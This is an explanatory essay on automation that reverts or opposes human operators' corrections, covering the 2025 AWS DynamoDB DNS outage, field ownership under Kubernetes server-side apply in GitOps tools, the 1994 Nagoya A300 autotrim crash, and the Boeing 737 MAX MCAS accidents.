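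The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 started in the automation for DNS, the system that translates a service's name into the network addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to unlucky timing. A program called the DNS Planner writes plans for spreading traffic among the machines behind DynamoDB, a widely used database service. Three independent copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use.

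That night one Enactor ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional name, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Meanwhile, another Enactor had applied the newest plan and was deleting plans many generations older. It deleted the old plan that had just come into use, which removed every network address for DynamoDB's main regional name and left the system in a state that no Enactor could update. DynamoDB's DNS failed at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers had to restore the records by hand, which took until 2:25 am.

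So at first, a loop that restored the correct state would have helped the operators. Later that morning, automation began to hinder them. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic among machines, use health checks to take faulty machines out of service. Because of a backlog, new machines were going into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed the checks even when they were otherwise healthy. These failures triggered an automatic failover that removed working capacity. Engineers disabled the failover at 9:36 am, which restored the capacity, and re-enabled it at 2:09 pm. AWS also turned off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

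In this case, the off switches worked, and nothing turned the automation back on before the engineers were ready. AWS also said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove during a failover, much like Reddit's limit on terminating servers.

### Recording who set a value

Puppet's half-hourly check showed only that the autoscaler's state differed from the recorded one. It didn't show whether a person had stopped the autoscaler, or who. Kubernetes supplies some of this information through a feature called server-side apply.

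As Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes it, the cluster keeps a record of who manages each field in an object. The manager might be a controller or a tool that a person is using. Usually it is whichever of them last changed the value. If a program uses server-side apply to change a field that belongs to another manager, the cluster rejects the request and reports a conflict. The program, or the person running it, can resolve the conflict in three ways:

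1. It can force the change, which overwrites the value and makes it the field's only manager.
2. It can give up the field by leaving it out of the next request. The live value stays as it is, under the other manager.
3. It can accept the live value by copying it into its own request, after which both managers share the field.

If the live value is an operator's emergency fix, the controller undoes that fix by forcing its change, and defers to the operator by either giving up control of the field or accepting the live value.

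Ordinary edits do not go through this check. When an engineer changes a field with a plain update, the cluster accepts the new value and makes the engineer's tool the field's manager, even if another tool managed it before. This helps in an emergency because the fix takes effect at once. The conflict arises when the deployment tool next applies its manifest, and whether the fix survives depends on how that tool handles conflicts.

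Conflicts often involve two controllers and no person, commonly over how many copies of a program to run. The manifest in Git usually contains a fixed number, but many teams also use the HorizontalPodAutoscaler, the part of Kubernetes that changes the number as demand rises and falls. Flux's announcement describes a small cluster where the manifest specified many more copies than the autoscaler's minimum. Every time Flux restored the higher number, the cluster ran out of room, so a third controller added a machine. The HorizontalPodAutoscaler then cut the number back down, the new machine sat idle, and the cluster removed it. This cycle repeated at every check until it became a serious incident.

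A user can solve this by deleting the number from the manifest and leaving the field to the autoscaler, but only after the autoscaler has written to the field. Before then, deleting the number leaves the field with no manager, and the cluster resets it to its default of 1. A busy website running on three copies would suddenly drop to one copy.

The simplest safe method is to leave the number of copies in the manifest until the user gets a conflict over it, a sign that the autoscaler has taken over the field. A user who doesn't want to wait can apply a second manifest containing only that number, under a temporary manager name such as "handover-to-hpa". The temporary manager keeps the number at three while the user deletes it from the main manifest. When the autoscaler first changes the number, the cluster removes the temporary manager. Critch and Krueger's point about aircraft applies here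 on a small scale, because something has to control the field throughout the handover.

In August 2026, Flux introduced a more permanent arrangement that lets users list fields for it to ignore. If another manager has claimed such a field through server-side apply, Flux gives it up. Otherwise, Flux adopts the live value, so even an edit made with kubectl survives. Flux still corrects every other field. However, it also ignores later changes in Git to a listed field that another controller manages, which may confuse somebody who corrects the value there. Argo CD can likewise ignore particular fields, or all the fields that belong to particular managers.

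### When controllers force their values

Kubernetes strongly recommends that most controllers always force their changes to the objects they own and manage. Kubernetes' *Server Side Apply Is Great And You Should Be Using It* (2022) explains that a controller probably has no sensible way to handle a disagreement. If an autoscaler calculates that a program needs ten copies but another manager has set three, it can't determine which number is right and has no convenient way to get an answer from anyone. The advice assumes that each controller changes only a few fields and is unlikely to conflict with other managers over them.

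Deployment tools don't fit this assumption because they can change almost anything. The article makes an exception for them, partly because a conflict may mean that an on-call engineer has made an emergency fix. "You almost certainly don't want to override that automatically," it says. But the article concedes that the tool can't distinguish such a fix from an accidental or unauthorized change, so it recommends that the tool report the conflict to a person, who can force the Git version back onto the cluster or update Git to match the fix.

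Strimzi, a controller that runs the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, first tries to apply its settings without force. If that produces a conflict, it logs the conflict and tries again with force. In a demonstration by Strimzi's developers, a second program changed one of Strimzi's settings to "this-is-wrong" and added a setting of its own. At its next check, Strimzi logged a warning that named the changed field and the second program, then restored its own setting and left the added one alone. Strimzi overrides an operator just as Flux does by default, but an engineer whose change has vanished can find the reason in the log.

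Kluctl, a deployment tool, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its developer explains in Kubernetes' *Live and let live with Kluctl and Server Side Apply* that if another manager has taken over a field, Kluctl normally leaves the value alone and warns the user. It can do this field by field, so a conflict over one setting doesn't prevent it from updating the rest.

By default, Kluctl keeps changes made by other software but overwrites edits made with kubectl and other tools on its list of those people commonly use for manual changes. It treats these edits as temporary, even when an engineer has made them in an emergency. Engineers can protect an edit by making it under a different manager name, such as "admin-override", if they remember to do so at the time. But anyone with permission to edit the field can use that name, so it is little evidence that the change was a good idea.

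The Kubernetes autoscaler avoids this problem for one kind of override. Operators have long been able to pause it by setting the number of copies to zero. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, if the autoscaler's own minimum is above zero, it then stops making adjustments until somebody changes the number of copies or the minimum. GitLab changed one of its own controllers to respect the same signal. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* explains that staff needed to shut down components for backups without the controller restarting them.

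This signal became ambiguous when the autoscaler gained the ability to reduce a program to zero copies itself, which saves money when there is no work. Kubernetes (2026) describes the solution, which version 1.37 turns on by default. The autoscaler records each time it reduces a program to zero. If it later finds a program at zero with this record, it keeps watching for new work and restarts the program when some arrives. If there is no record, it treats the program as paused and leaves it alone.

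The autoscaler only needs a record of its own actions; it doesn't have to identify the operator or infer what the operator wants. It stops scaling whenever it finds a zero that it has no record of setting, so it sometimes stops when no operator has paused it. During an upgrade, for example, a component without the new feature may treat an automatic zero as a manual pause and leave the program off while work piles up.

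### The case for undoing manual changes

These tools should often overwrite manual changes, because the version in Git is usually the one people want. An engineer may run a command on the live shop while believing it is the test copy, or a developer may change a setting without permission. The 2022 Kubernetes article gives accidental and unauthorised edits as examples of changes that a company wants to notice and overwrite. According to Argo CD's documentation, automated sync also lets a company's release software deploy a new version by committing it to Git, without direct access to Argo CD's controls. Fewer programs can then change things outside the usual process.

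Undoing manual fixes also keeps the record accurate, because engineers have to record any fix they want to keep. If they could fix the live system without updating Git, the two would gradually diverge, and nobody could rely on Git to rebuild the system after a disaster. The rebuilt system would have every fault that engineers had fixed only by hand.

But reversion does little to stop an intruder who can edit Git or turn off automated sync. Reconciliation also spreads a mistake in Git as reliably as a correction. Google Cloud's procedure for stopping Config Sync is partly for cases where someone has committed a valid but wrong configuration and administrators need to limit its effects while they fix it.

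Some of Argo CD's defaults limit the harm a mistaken record can do. Automated sync doesn't delete resources from the cluster when they disappear from Git unless a team turns that behaviour on. Even then, a separate safeguard stops it from deleting everything in an application, in case an error has emptied the record.

Operators are often better off when the software reverts their fix quickly. An engineer whose fix disappears after 5 seconds is still at the keyboard and will probably look for the cause. If the fix lasts until a colleague's next commit, or for half an hour as it could at Reddit, the engineer may have moved on to work that depends on it.

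## Autopilots and autothrottles that counteract the pilot

A pilot and an autopilot can act on the same quantity through different actuators, so their inputs can build up in opposite directions while the aircraft flies almost normally, until one actuator reaches the end of its travel. By contrast, when Flux or Argo CD reverts a manual fix, it writes to the same field as the engineer, so one value replaces the other.

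### Two control surfaces for one angle

An aircraft's elevators, hinged to the back of its horizontal tail, raise or lower the nose. On airliners such as the Airbus A300, the whole horizontal tail, called the trimmable horizontal stabiliser, also pivots to do this. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account of the Nagoya crash, puts the stabiliser's area at about three times that of the elevators, so one degree of stabiliser has considerably more effect than one degree of elevator. But the stabiliser moves slowly, and at Nagoya it took about 18 seconds to turn seven degrees.

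The two surfaces normally work together. If an aircraft needs a steady nose-down input, the pilot moves the stabiliser until the elevators can return to neutral. This is called trimming, and it saves the pilot from the tiring work of holding the control column forward. When the autopilot is flying, a function called autotrim does this instead. Autotrim behaves much like integral action, because it keeps moving the stabiliser as long as the aircraft is off its intended path. It also provides a kind of bumpless transfer, since a well-trimmed aircraft doesn't lurch when the autopilot disengages.

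Airbus also gave pilots a way to overpower a faulty autopilot, as aviation authorities required. If the pilot pushed the column with a force of about 20 kg, a mechanical link disconnected the autopilot's motor from the elevators until the pilot let go. However, the autopilot stayed engaged while the pilot pushed, and autotrim still controlled the stabiliser, which was more powerful than the elevators.

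Suppose the autopilot's mode calls for a climb and the pilot pushes the nose down. The elevators follow the pilot's input, so the aircraft doesn't climb, and autotrim moves the stabiliser further nose-up. The pilot then has to push harder to get the same result. For a while the two inputs roughly cancel, and the flight path shows little of how large each has become.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines flight 140 from Taipei was on a normal approach to Nagoya at 8:14 p.m., with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The lever was below the knob of the thrust lever and moved in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob.

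The engines' thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told the first officer to "disengage it", most likely meaning the go-around mode. The first officer was already pushing the column to get back down to the proper path. Thirteen seconds after he touched the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which one, but thought the crew may have wanted help returning to the path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots engaged in that mode and started steering the aircraft towards a climb.

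The flight recorder shows what happened next. The times in this table run from the moment the first officer triggered the lever:

| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevators, nose-down | Nose above horizon | Speed, knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Go-around lever triggered | 5.3° | 0.3° | 4.0° | 141 |
| 13 | Autopilots engaged | 5.3° | 3.5° | 5.3° | 145 |
| 26 | Aircraft descending again | 9.5° | 6.0° | 1.8° | 141 |
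| 32 | Stabiliser near its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° | 3.5° | 138 |
| 44 | Autopilots disengaged | 12.3° | 9.9° | 5.5° | 129 |
| 52 | Stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° | 8.6° | 127 |
| 58 | Captain takes control | 12.3° | 14.1° | 10.6° | 128 |
| 66 | Captain abandons the landing | 12.3° | 14.1° | 21.5° | 135 |
| 80 | Aircraft stalls | 8.1° | 11.7° | 52.2° | 87 |
| 100 | Impact | | | | |

For the first half-minute, the correction seemed to be working. The first officer reduced thrust and kept pushing the column, and by 32 seconds the aircraft was descending at about 1,000 feet a minute. But he was using more and more of the elevators' travel to cancel the stabiliser. He also pressed the trim switch on his control wheel on three occasions, probably to relieve the heavy force on the column, but the switch did nothing while the autopilots were engaged. The captain reminded him twice that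 the aircraft was in go-around mode and told him to push harder.

At 44 seconds, the first officer disengaged the autopilots. This stopped autotrim but left the stabiliser where autotrim had put it, and he told the captain that he still couldn't push the nose down. The heater controller with no anti-windup had the same problem when its operator let go, but what kept opposing the operator there was a number in memory. In the aircraft it was the position of the stabiliser, a large part of the tail, which disengaging the autopilots could not reset.

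A third automatic function, called alpha floor, then made things worse. As the nose rose and the speed fell, the wings met the air at a steeper angle. Alpha floor responds to this by applying maximum thrust to prevent a stall (a loss of lift because the angle is too steep). The A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust also pushes the nose up. This would have been easier to control with the stabiliser in a normal position, but the elevators had already moved much of the way to their limit. Four months after the crash, the NTSB linked this burst of thrust to a call from the captain, but the Japanese investigators later traced it to alpha floor.

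The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and briefly reduced thrust, but the aircraft began to climb. He then gave up on landing and applied full thrust. The crew now wanted to climb, as the autopilots had been set to do, but the stabiliser position left over from the earlier conflict made the climb uncontrollable. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet, and fell.

The captain could have turned the stabiliser back with the trim switch, which worked again once the autopilots were off. He used it only in short bursts, which moved the stabiliser by 1.4 degrees in eight seconds. The commission concluded that he didn't realise where the stabiliser was. In comments appended to the report, Taiwan's representative thought the captain couldn't trim for longer because he was busy holding the column forward.

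### One push with several effects

The effect of pushing the column on this aircraft depended on the autopilot's mode:

| Mode | Effect of pushing the column |
|---|---|
| Most modes, such as altitude hold | A force above 15 kg (about 33 pounds) disengaged the autopilot |
| Capturing the glide path before landing | A moderate push moved the elevators in proportion, and the autopilot resumed when the pilot let go |
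| Final phase of an automatic landing, below 400 feet | A hard push moved the elevators, but the autopilot stayed engaged and trimmed against the pilot |
| Go-around, at any height | The same as in the final phase of an automatic landing |

The NTSB letter described a slightly different rule, under which force on the column disengaged the autopilot in any mode above 1,500 feet. In the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's account, the exemption for go-around mode had no upper altitude limit.

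A pilot could therefore learn that pushing either disconnected the autopilot or helped it, and then find that the same push did neither in go-around mode. The commission thought the crew might have generalised from the glide-path case in this way. It also thought the captain, who had flown Boeing 747s, might have expected to be able to override the autopilot on the A300 as well.

Leaving go-around mode was also difficult. A crew that still wanted to land would naturally press the land mode button, but this had no effect while go-around mode was active. The pilots first had to select another mode for the aircraft's vertical path and another for its direction. Changing only the vertical mode removed "GO AROUND" from the display but left part of the function active, although the manual suggested that either selection would end go-around mode. The commission thought the crew had probably pressed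 only the land button.

Other controls worked in every mode. Either pilot could press the red button on the control wheel to disengage both autopilots, or turn the manual trim wheel, which also disconnected the automatic trim. The crew could therefore have stopped the autopilot at any time, but they first had to suspect it, and very little in the cockpit pointed to it.

During development, the aircraft had a warning that might have helped. A distinctive sound called the whooler played whenever the stabiliser moved for long, whether a pilot or the autopilot was moving it. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority asked Airbus to reduce the noise in the last moments of automatic landings, when the warning went off too often. Airbus instead disabled it whenever the autopilot was in command. To notice the movement, pilots then had to rely on a position indicator and a pair of striped trim wheels on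 the central pedestal, outside their normal view in a darkened cockpit.

The force on the column was also a clue, but only the first officer could feel it, and he was slow to report it. Taiwan's representative added that the first officer may have had trouble interpreting it. The extra thrust from the go-around lever had already made the column heavy before the stabiliser moved, so there was no distinct moment when the force would have seemed to have a new cause.

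### Similar conflicts before and after Nagoya

Crews had encountered this problem at least three times before. In March 1985, an A300-600 descending on autopilot reached the altitude the crew had selected, and the autopilot switched to holding that altitude. The crew apparently thought the autopilot was off and pushed the column to keep descending. Autotrim ran the stabiliser to its nose-up limit. When the crew added power, the nose rose to 24 degrees, but the autopilot then changed mode and began trimming the other way. A few seconds later, the captain took over and used the manual trim, which disengaged the autopilot.

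In response, Airbus designed the rule that a 15 kg force disengages the autopilot, and the French authorities approved it in March 1988. The rule would probably have prevented the 1985 incident, because the autopilot was in altitude hold. But Airbus exempted go-around mode, and the next two incidents happened in that mode.

At Helsinki in January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally hit the go-around levers during an approach, much as the first officer did at Nagoya. He pushed against the autopilot to spare his passengers an abrupt pull-up. The stabiliser reached 8 degrees nose-up before the autopilot disengaged, and both pilots still believed it was engaged. When the captain chose to go around, the nose rose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. He started turning the trim wheel by hand, told the first officer to keep turning it, and recovered the aircraft.

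In the third incident, in February 1991, air traffic control told the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 to abandon their approach to Moscow. The crew deliberately selected go-around mode. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column to make the climb gentler, and autotrim moved the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up. At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off at the chosen altitude. The pilot was still pushing the column, which disengaged the autopilot in this mode, although it had not done so in go-around mode.

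By then the disengagement rule could do little good, because it disconnected the autopilot but left the stabiliser close to its limit. Thrust was high, and the crew did not know that the autopilot had disengaged or where the stabiliser was. The nose rose to 88 degrees and the speed fell to 30 knots. The aircraft stalled, dropped to about 1,500 feet and climbed again. It did this repeatedly, reaching 11,755 feet on the fourth climb. The crew finally recovered because they reduced thrust and unintentionally operated the electric trim.

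In September 1994, the pilot of an A310 approaching Paris Orly had switched off the autopilot but left on the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed or thrust. When the crew extended the flaps, the aircraft was two knots too fast for the new setting, so the automatic system changed mode and the thrust levers began to move slowly forward. The crew didn't recognise the change, and about twenty seconds later they pulled the levers sharply back.

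The pilot then held the trim switch nose-up while pushing the column forward, and the thrust levers went forward again, almost to full power. The nose rose from 6 to 59 degrees. The aircraft stalled at about 4,000 feet, and the crew regained control at 830 feet. French investigators attributed the incident directly to the pilot's trimming, so it isn't another case of an autopilot reverting an override, but it shows that a badly placed stabiliser is dangerous whether a person or a machine has moved it.

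The Orly incident also gives reason to be cautious about relying on warnings. The whooler sounded for ten seconds while the stabiliser moved, and it didn't stop the pilot. But he was moving the stabiliser with his own switch, so he would have expected the sound. At Nagoya, neither pilot had asked for the stabiliser to move, so the same sound might well have been more useful.

### The modification that China Airlines postponed

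Airbus published a remedy ten months before the Nagoya crash. Its service bulletin of 24 June 1993 offered airlines new software for the A300-600's flight control computers. With this software, a 15 kg push would also disengage the autopilot in go-around mode if the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this change would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser position at Nagoya. The autopilots engaged at about 1,040 feet, and the first officer needed about 20 kg of force to move the elevators against them, which was well above the new threshold. The autopilots would have disconnected almost immediately, so the stabiliser would not have moved far.

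China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and decided to apply it, but only when a computer needed repair. The airline didn't have the equipment to make the change itself, so it would have had to send each computer to the manufacturer's workshop in Singapore, which didn't start this work until December. No computer failed between the bulletin's publication and the crash, so none of the airline's aircraft received the new software.

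The plan would have been slow even without that bad luck. The airline had six of these aircraft with two computers each, and it sent four failed computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992. At the 1992 rate, replacing the software in all twelve computers then in service would have taken a year and a half, even if no computer failed twice.

Airbus gave the airline little reason to hurry. It classed the change as "recommended", one step below "mandatory". Its bulletin listed the new disengagement rule among several benefits for operations and passenger comfort, such as steadier altitude-keeping in turbulence, and didn't explain that crews had nearly lost aircraft without it. The commission criticised Airbus for this and for taking three to four years after the incidents to produce modifications. It also thought the French aviation authority should have made the change mandatory sooner.

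After the Nagoya crash, the airline and regulators moved faster. China Airlines had modified its aircraft by 7 September 1994. The French authority ordered the change in August and allowed 24 months to complete it, while the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed 60 days.

The new software still left a gap near the ground. Below 400 feet, a pilot could keep pushing against an engaged autopilot while autotrim opposed the push. Airbus argued that pilots needed only slight inputs there, but the NTSB was concerned that the stabiliser would still have time to reach its limit before landing. It recommended that a pilot's push should disengage the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode. The French authorities were preparing a further order to cover the gap when they commented on the Japanese report.

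### Crew error or design

In their comments on the draft report, French investigators mainly blamed the crew. They argued that every pilot learns to disconnect an autopilot that behaves unexpectedly and instinctively trims away a heavy column force. They pointed out that the manual had warned about this exact conflict since January 1991, and that the first officer had practised it in a simulator in 1992. They also noted that official investigators had blamed the Helsinki and Moscow incidents on how the crews operated their aircraft. The captain at Helsinki was ill, and the Interflug pilots had previously flown only an older Soviet airliner with at least four crew members.

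Some of this is persuasive. The pilots at Nagoya knew that go-around mode was active, had a disconnect button under their hands, and took 31 seconds to use it. They also communicated poorly. The first officer didn't tell the captain how hard he had to push, or that he couldn't change the mode, and the captain didn't check whether anyone had carried out his instructions.

The training and the manual were weaker than the French comments suggest. The first officer's training record has a mark beside the exercise on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not find out what he had done. The captain's training checklist didn't include the exercise, and according to French and Taiwanese officials, the simulator he used didn't reproduce the override in go-around mode. The manual presented the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot,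 then warned pilots not to work against the autopilot. A pilot who suspected a malfunction could reasonably have read the manual as permission to push against the autopilot.

The manual's main advice was also incomplete. Pilots who encountered abnormal behaviour in these modes were supposed to check the autopilot and, if it was engaged, disconnect it and take over. The first officer disconnected it, but the aircraft remained dangerous because of the stabiliser. Airbus finally warned of this nine days after the crash, when it messaged airlines that pilots should expect an out-of-trim aircraft if they disconnected the autopilot after an override. The French investigators pointed to a separate emergency procedure, which was to hold the trim wheel and trim as necessary, and something like it had worked at Helsinki. But a crew had to recognise the problem before they could choose that procedure.

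The earlier incidents make it hard to treat Nagoya as one crew's failure. The crews had different backgrounds and different reasons for pushing, but ended up with the same two control surfaces at opposite extremes. The incidents show that ordinary, qualified pilots could make this mistake and had great difficulty diagnosing it in time. We can't tell from them how likely the mistake was, because they don't include the times pilots pushed against the autopilot, noticed the problem and disconnected it without incident.

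Other manufacturers had also built autopilots that made the mistake less dangerous. The NTSB found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in response to several pilot actions, including pushing the column, using the trim switch, or moving the elevators away from the position the autopilot had commanded. Some designs had switches that cut the electric trim when the column and the stabiliser moved in opposite directions, a safeguard relevant to Boeing's later MCAS software. Others prevented the autopilot from trimming nose-up during a go-around. These protections all worked at any height and in any autopilot mode. The NTSB thought that either automatic disconnection or a warning that the stabiliser was moving would probably have prevented the Nagoya crash.

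The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes that had acted as a chain or in combination, and declined to choose between the two explanations. The list included the pilots' mistakes, the position of the go-around lever, the missing warning, alpha floor and the handling of the service bulletin. Taiwan's representative objected that something should count as a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it. That test would shorten the list but not settle the argument, because the first officer's slip with the lever and the autopilot's failure to disengage would both pass.

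It is better to weigh them by how reliably each could be changed. Airlines can train pilots to avoid the lever and distrust the autopilot, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended that China Airlines do so. But it also warned that people think less well under stress, and that routine training can only partly prepare a crew for a rare emergency. A software change that disengages the autopilot works even if the pilot has misunderstood the situation, because the pilot mistakenly pushes harder, and that triggers the disengagement.

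Automatic disengagement also has to happen early. At Moscow it came after the stabiliser had almost reached its limit, and the aircraft stalled anyway. The commission therefore went beyond a better disconnect rule and asked Airbus for functions to prevent the stabiliser and elevators from moving into opposing positions, and for a direct warning if the stabiliser kept moving for too long, whether or not the autopilot was engaged.

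## MCAS: when the pilot's correction reset the system

Boeing's 737 has long had a safeguard of the kind the Nagoya investigators wanted, with switches on the control column that cut the electric trim when it opposes the pilot. On the 737 MAX, which airlines began receiving in 2017, Boeing bypassed part of this safeguard for a new function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot was pulling the nose up, so the switches would have stopped it.

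Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS. The pilots could stop MCAS at any moment with the trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset the system, and five seconds after the pilot let go, it could push the nose down again.

### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger, more powerful engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that these engines made the control column feel too light in a few unusual situations, such as tight turns and the approach to a stall. Regulations require a heavier pull in those situations. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) was high, MCAS therefore moved the stabiliser nose-down, so the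 pilot had to pull harder to keep raising the nose.

Indonesia's accident investigators, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT, 2019), describe the original logic in their final report on the first crash. Together with the FAA's account, it comes to this:

1. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second.
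2. The size of the push, at most 2.5 degrees, depended on the aircraft's speed and angle of attack. It did not depend on where the stabiliser already was.
3. When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back and reset.
4. If a pilot used the electric trim switch, MCAS stopped immediately. This also reset it, and if the angle of attack still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS began a new push.

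The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side.

### How the pushes added up

The cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, with 0 at the nose-down limit. Suppose an aircraft is in trim at 5 units and a faulty sensor sets off a full push, which takes about nine seconds and leaves the stabiliser at 2.5. If the pilot trims back to 5, the next push again ends at 2.5, and the pilot can repeat this indefinitely. If the pilot trims back only half a unit, the next push starts from 3 and ends at 0.5, almost at the limit.

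According to KNKT, the design assumed that pilots would always trim all the way back. This took longer than the push because, with the flaps up, the pilot's switch moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At one point on the Lion Air flight, eight seconds of trimming recovered 1.6 units. At that rate, a pilot would have to hold the switch for about 12 seconds to undo a full push.

Any trim correction by the pilot, however short, reset MCAS. A one-second tap of the trim switch could recover a fifth of a unit and allow MCAS to push the nose down by another 2.5 units. If the pilot had never touched the switch, MCAS would have pushed only once for as long as the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, but the pilot would have had to hold a very heavy control column.

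With a working sensor, the reset was reasonable, because the control column might again feel too light if the angle of attack was still high after the pilot had trimmed the aircraft. Unlike the autopilots at Nagoya, MCAS responded to the pilot's trim switch. But it was designed to treat the switch's release as a sign that the aircraft was back in trim, even when the pilot had barely begun to correct the problem.

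### Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with 189 people on board. Engineers had replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, but the replacement was miscalibrated, and the two sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

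About two minutes after takeoff, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps again, and extending them kept MCAS off for nearly three minutes, until they came back up. In the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up, usually returning the stabiliser to between 5 and 6 units. For much of this time, the first officer was reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

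The captain then asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline of the handover includes no mention of the trimming. The last minute went as follows, with times in seconds from 23:31:00 UTC:

| Seconds | Event | Stabiliser afterwards, units | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS pushes for 8 seconds, from 5.4 units | 3.4 | |
| 8 | First officer trims for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 15 | MCAS pushes for 3 seconds, then first officer trims for 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
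| 19 | First officer trims for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS pushes for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 36 | First officer trims for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 43 | MCAS pushes for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 46 | First officer trims for 2 seconds | | |
| 53 | MCAS activates again, and the recording ends a second later | | |

By the time the stabiliser reached 0.3 units, MCAS had trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed nose-up for only eight. His first tap on the switch recovered 0.1 units. Each time he released the switch, MCAS began trimming nose-down again four to six seconds later. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered "it's ok".

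The captain's long corrections had kept the aircraft flying but had not stopped MCAS, so whoever took over had to keep making them. The first officer may not have known that, because he had been busy with the checklist and the aircraft was nearly in trim when he took over.

### The flight before

The same aircraft had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. That crew disabled MCAS by using the cutout switches beside the thrust levers to disconnect power from the stabiliser's trim motor, and they continued the flight safely.

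In the maintenance log, they recorded disagreements in the airspeed and altitude readings, and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. They did not mention the stabiliser or the cutout switches in the entry, as KNKT reproduces it. Engineers in Jakarta flushed air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. The aircraft passed their tests, and they released it for flight 610.

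The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the failure could diagnose and handle it using existing procedures. This was weak evidence because it came from a single crew, and the next crew had failed with the same aircraft and fault. As an interim measure, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November 2018 to adopt a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It also told Boeing to address the software.

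### Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019

Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people on board. Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right sensor showed about 15. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, says the sensor manufacturer's analysis pointed to an impact, most likely with a bird.

Automation other than MCAS also relied on this reading. The reading produced a false minimum speed above the aircraft's 340-knot limit, so when the captain got the autopilot to engage, it lowered the nose to gain speed, then disconnected after 32 seconds. According to BEA, the damaged sensor also kept the autothrottle from changing mode, which left the engines at takeoff thrust.

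MCAS then moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. By then the captain was pulling with around 90 pounds (41 kg) of force, according to the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022). He trimmed for two seconds, which raised the stabiliser to 2.3 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and moved it to 0.4 units, according to the bureau's earlier *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The captain asked the first officer to trim with him, and nine seconds of trimming brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units.

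The first officer called for the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and the next MCAS command had no effect. But as at Nagoya, disengaging the automation left the stabiliser where the automation had put it. The switches also cut power to the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to move the stabiliser back.

The crew could still turn the stabiliser by hand with a wheel beside each pilot. But the thrust was still at its takeoff setting, and the aircraft accelerated past its speed limit. BEA says the speed and the poor trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable. The stabiliser drifted from 2.3 to 2.1 units over two and a half minutes while the pilots pulled on the column.

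The flight recorder then shows electric trim working again, so somebody must have turned the power back on. A short nose-up input returned the stabiliser to 2.3 units. About five seconds after that input ended, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabiliser to 1 unit. The nose dropped even though the pilots pulled back with up to 110 pounds (50 kg) of force, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds after that activation began.

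### The dispute over the crew

The Ethiopian bureau's statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS caused by the faulty sensor reading, and does not mention the crew. The American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had contributed but thought the report left out too much. AirInsight reports that the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its comments on its own website because the Ethiopian report had not included them.

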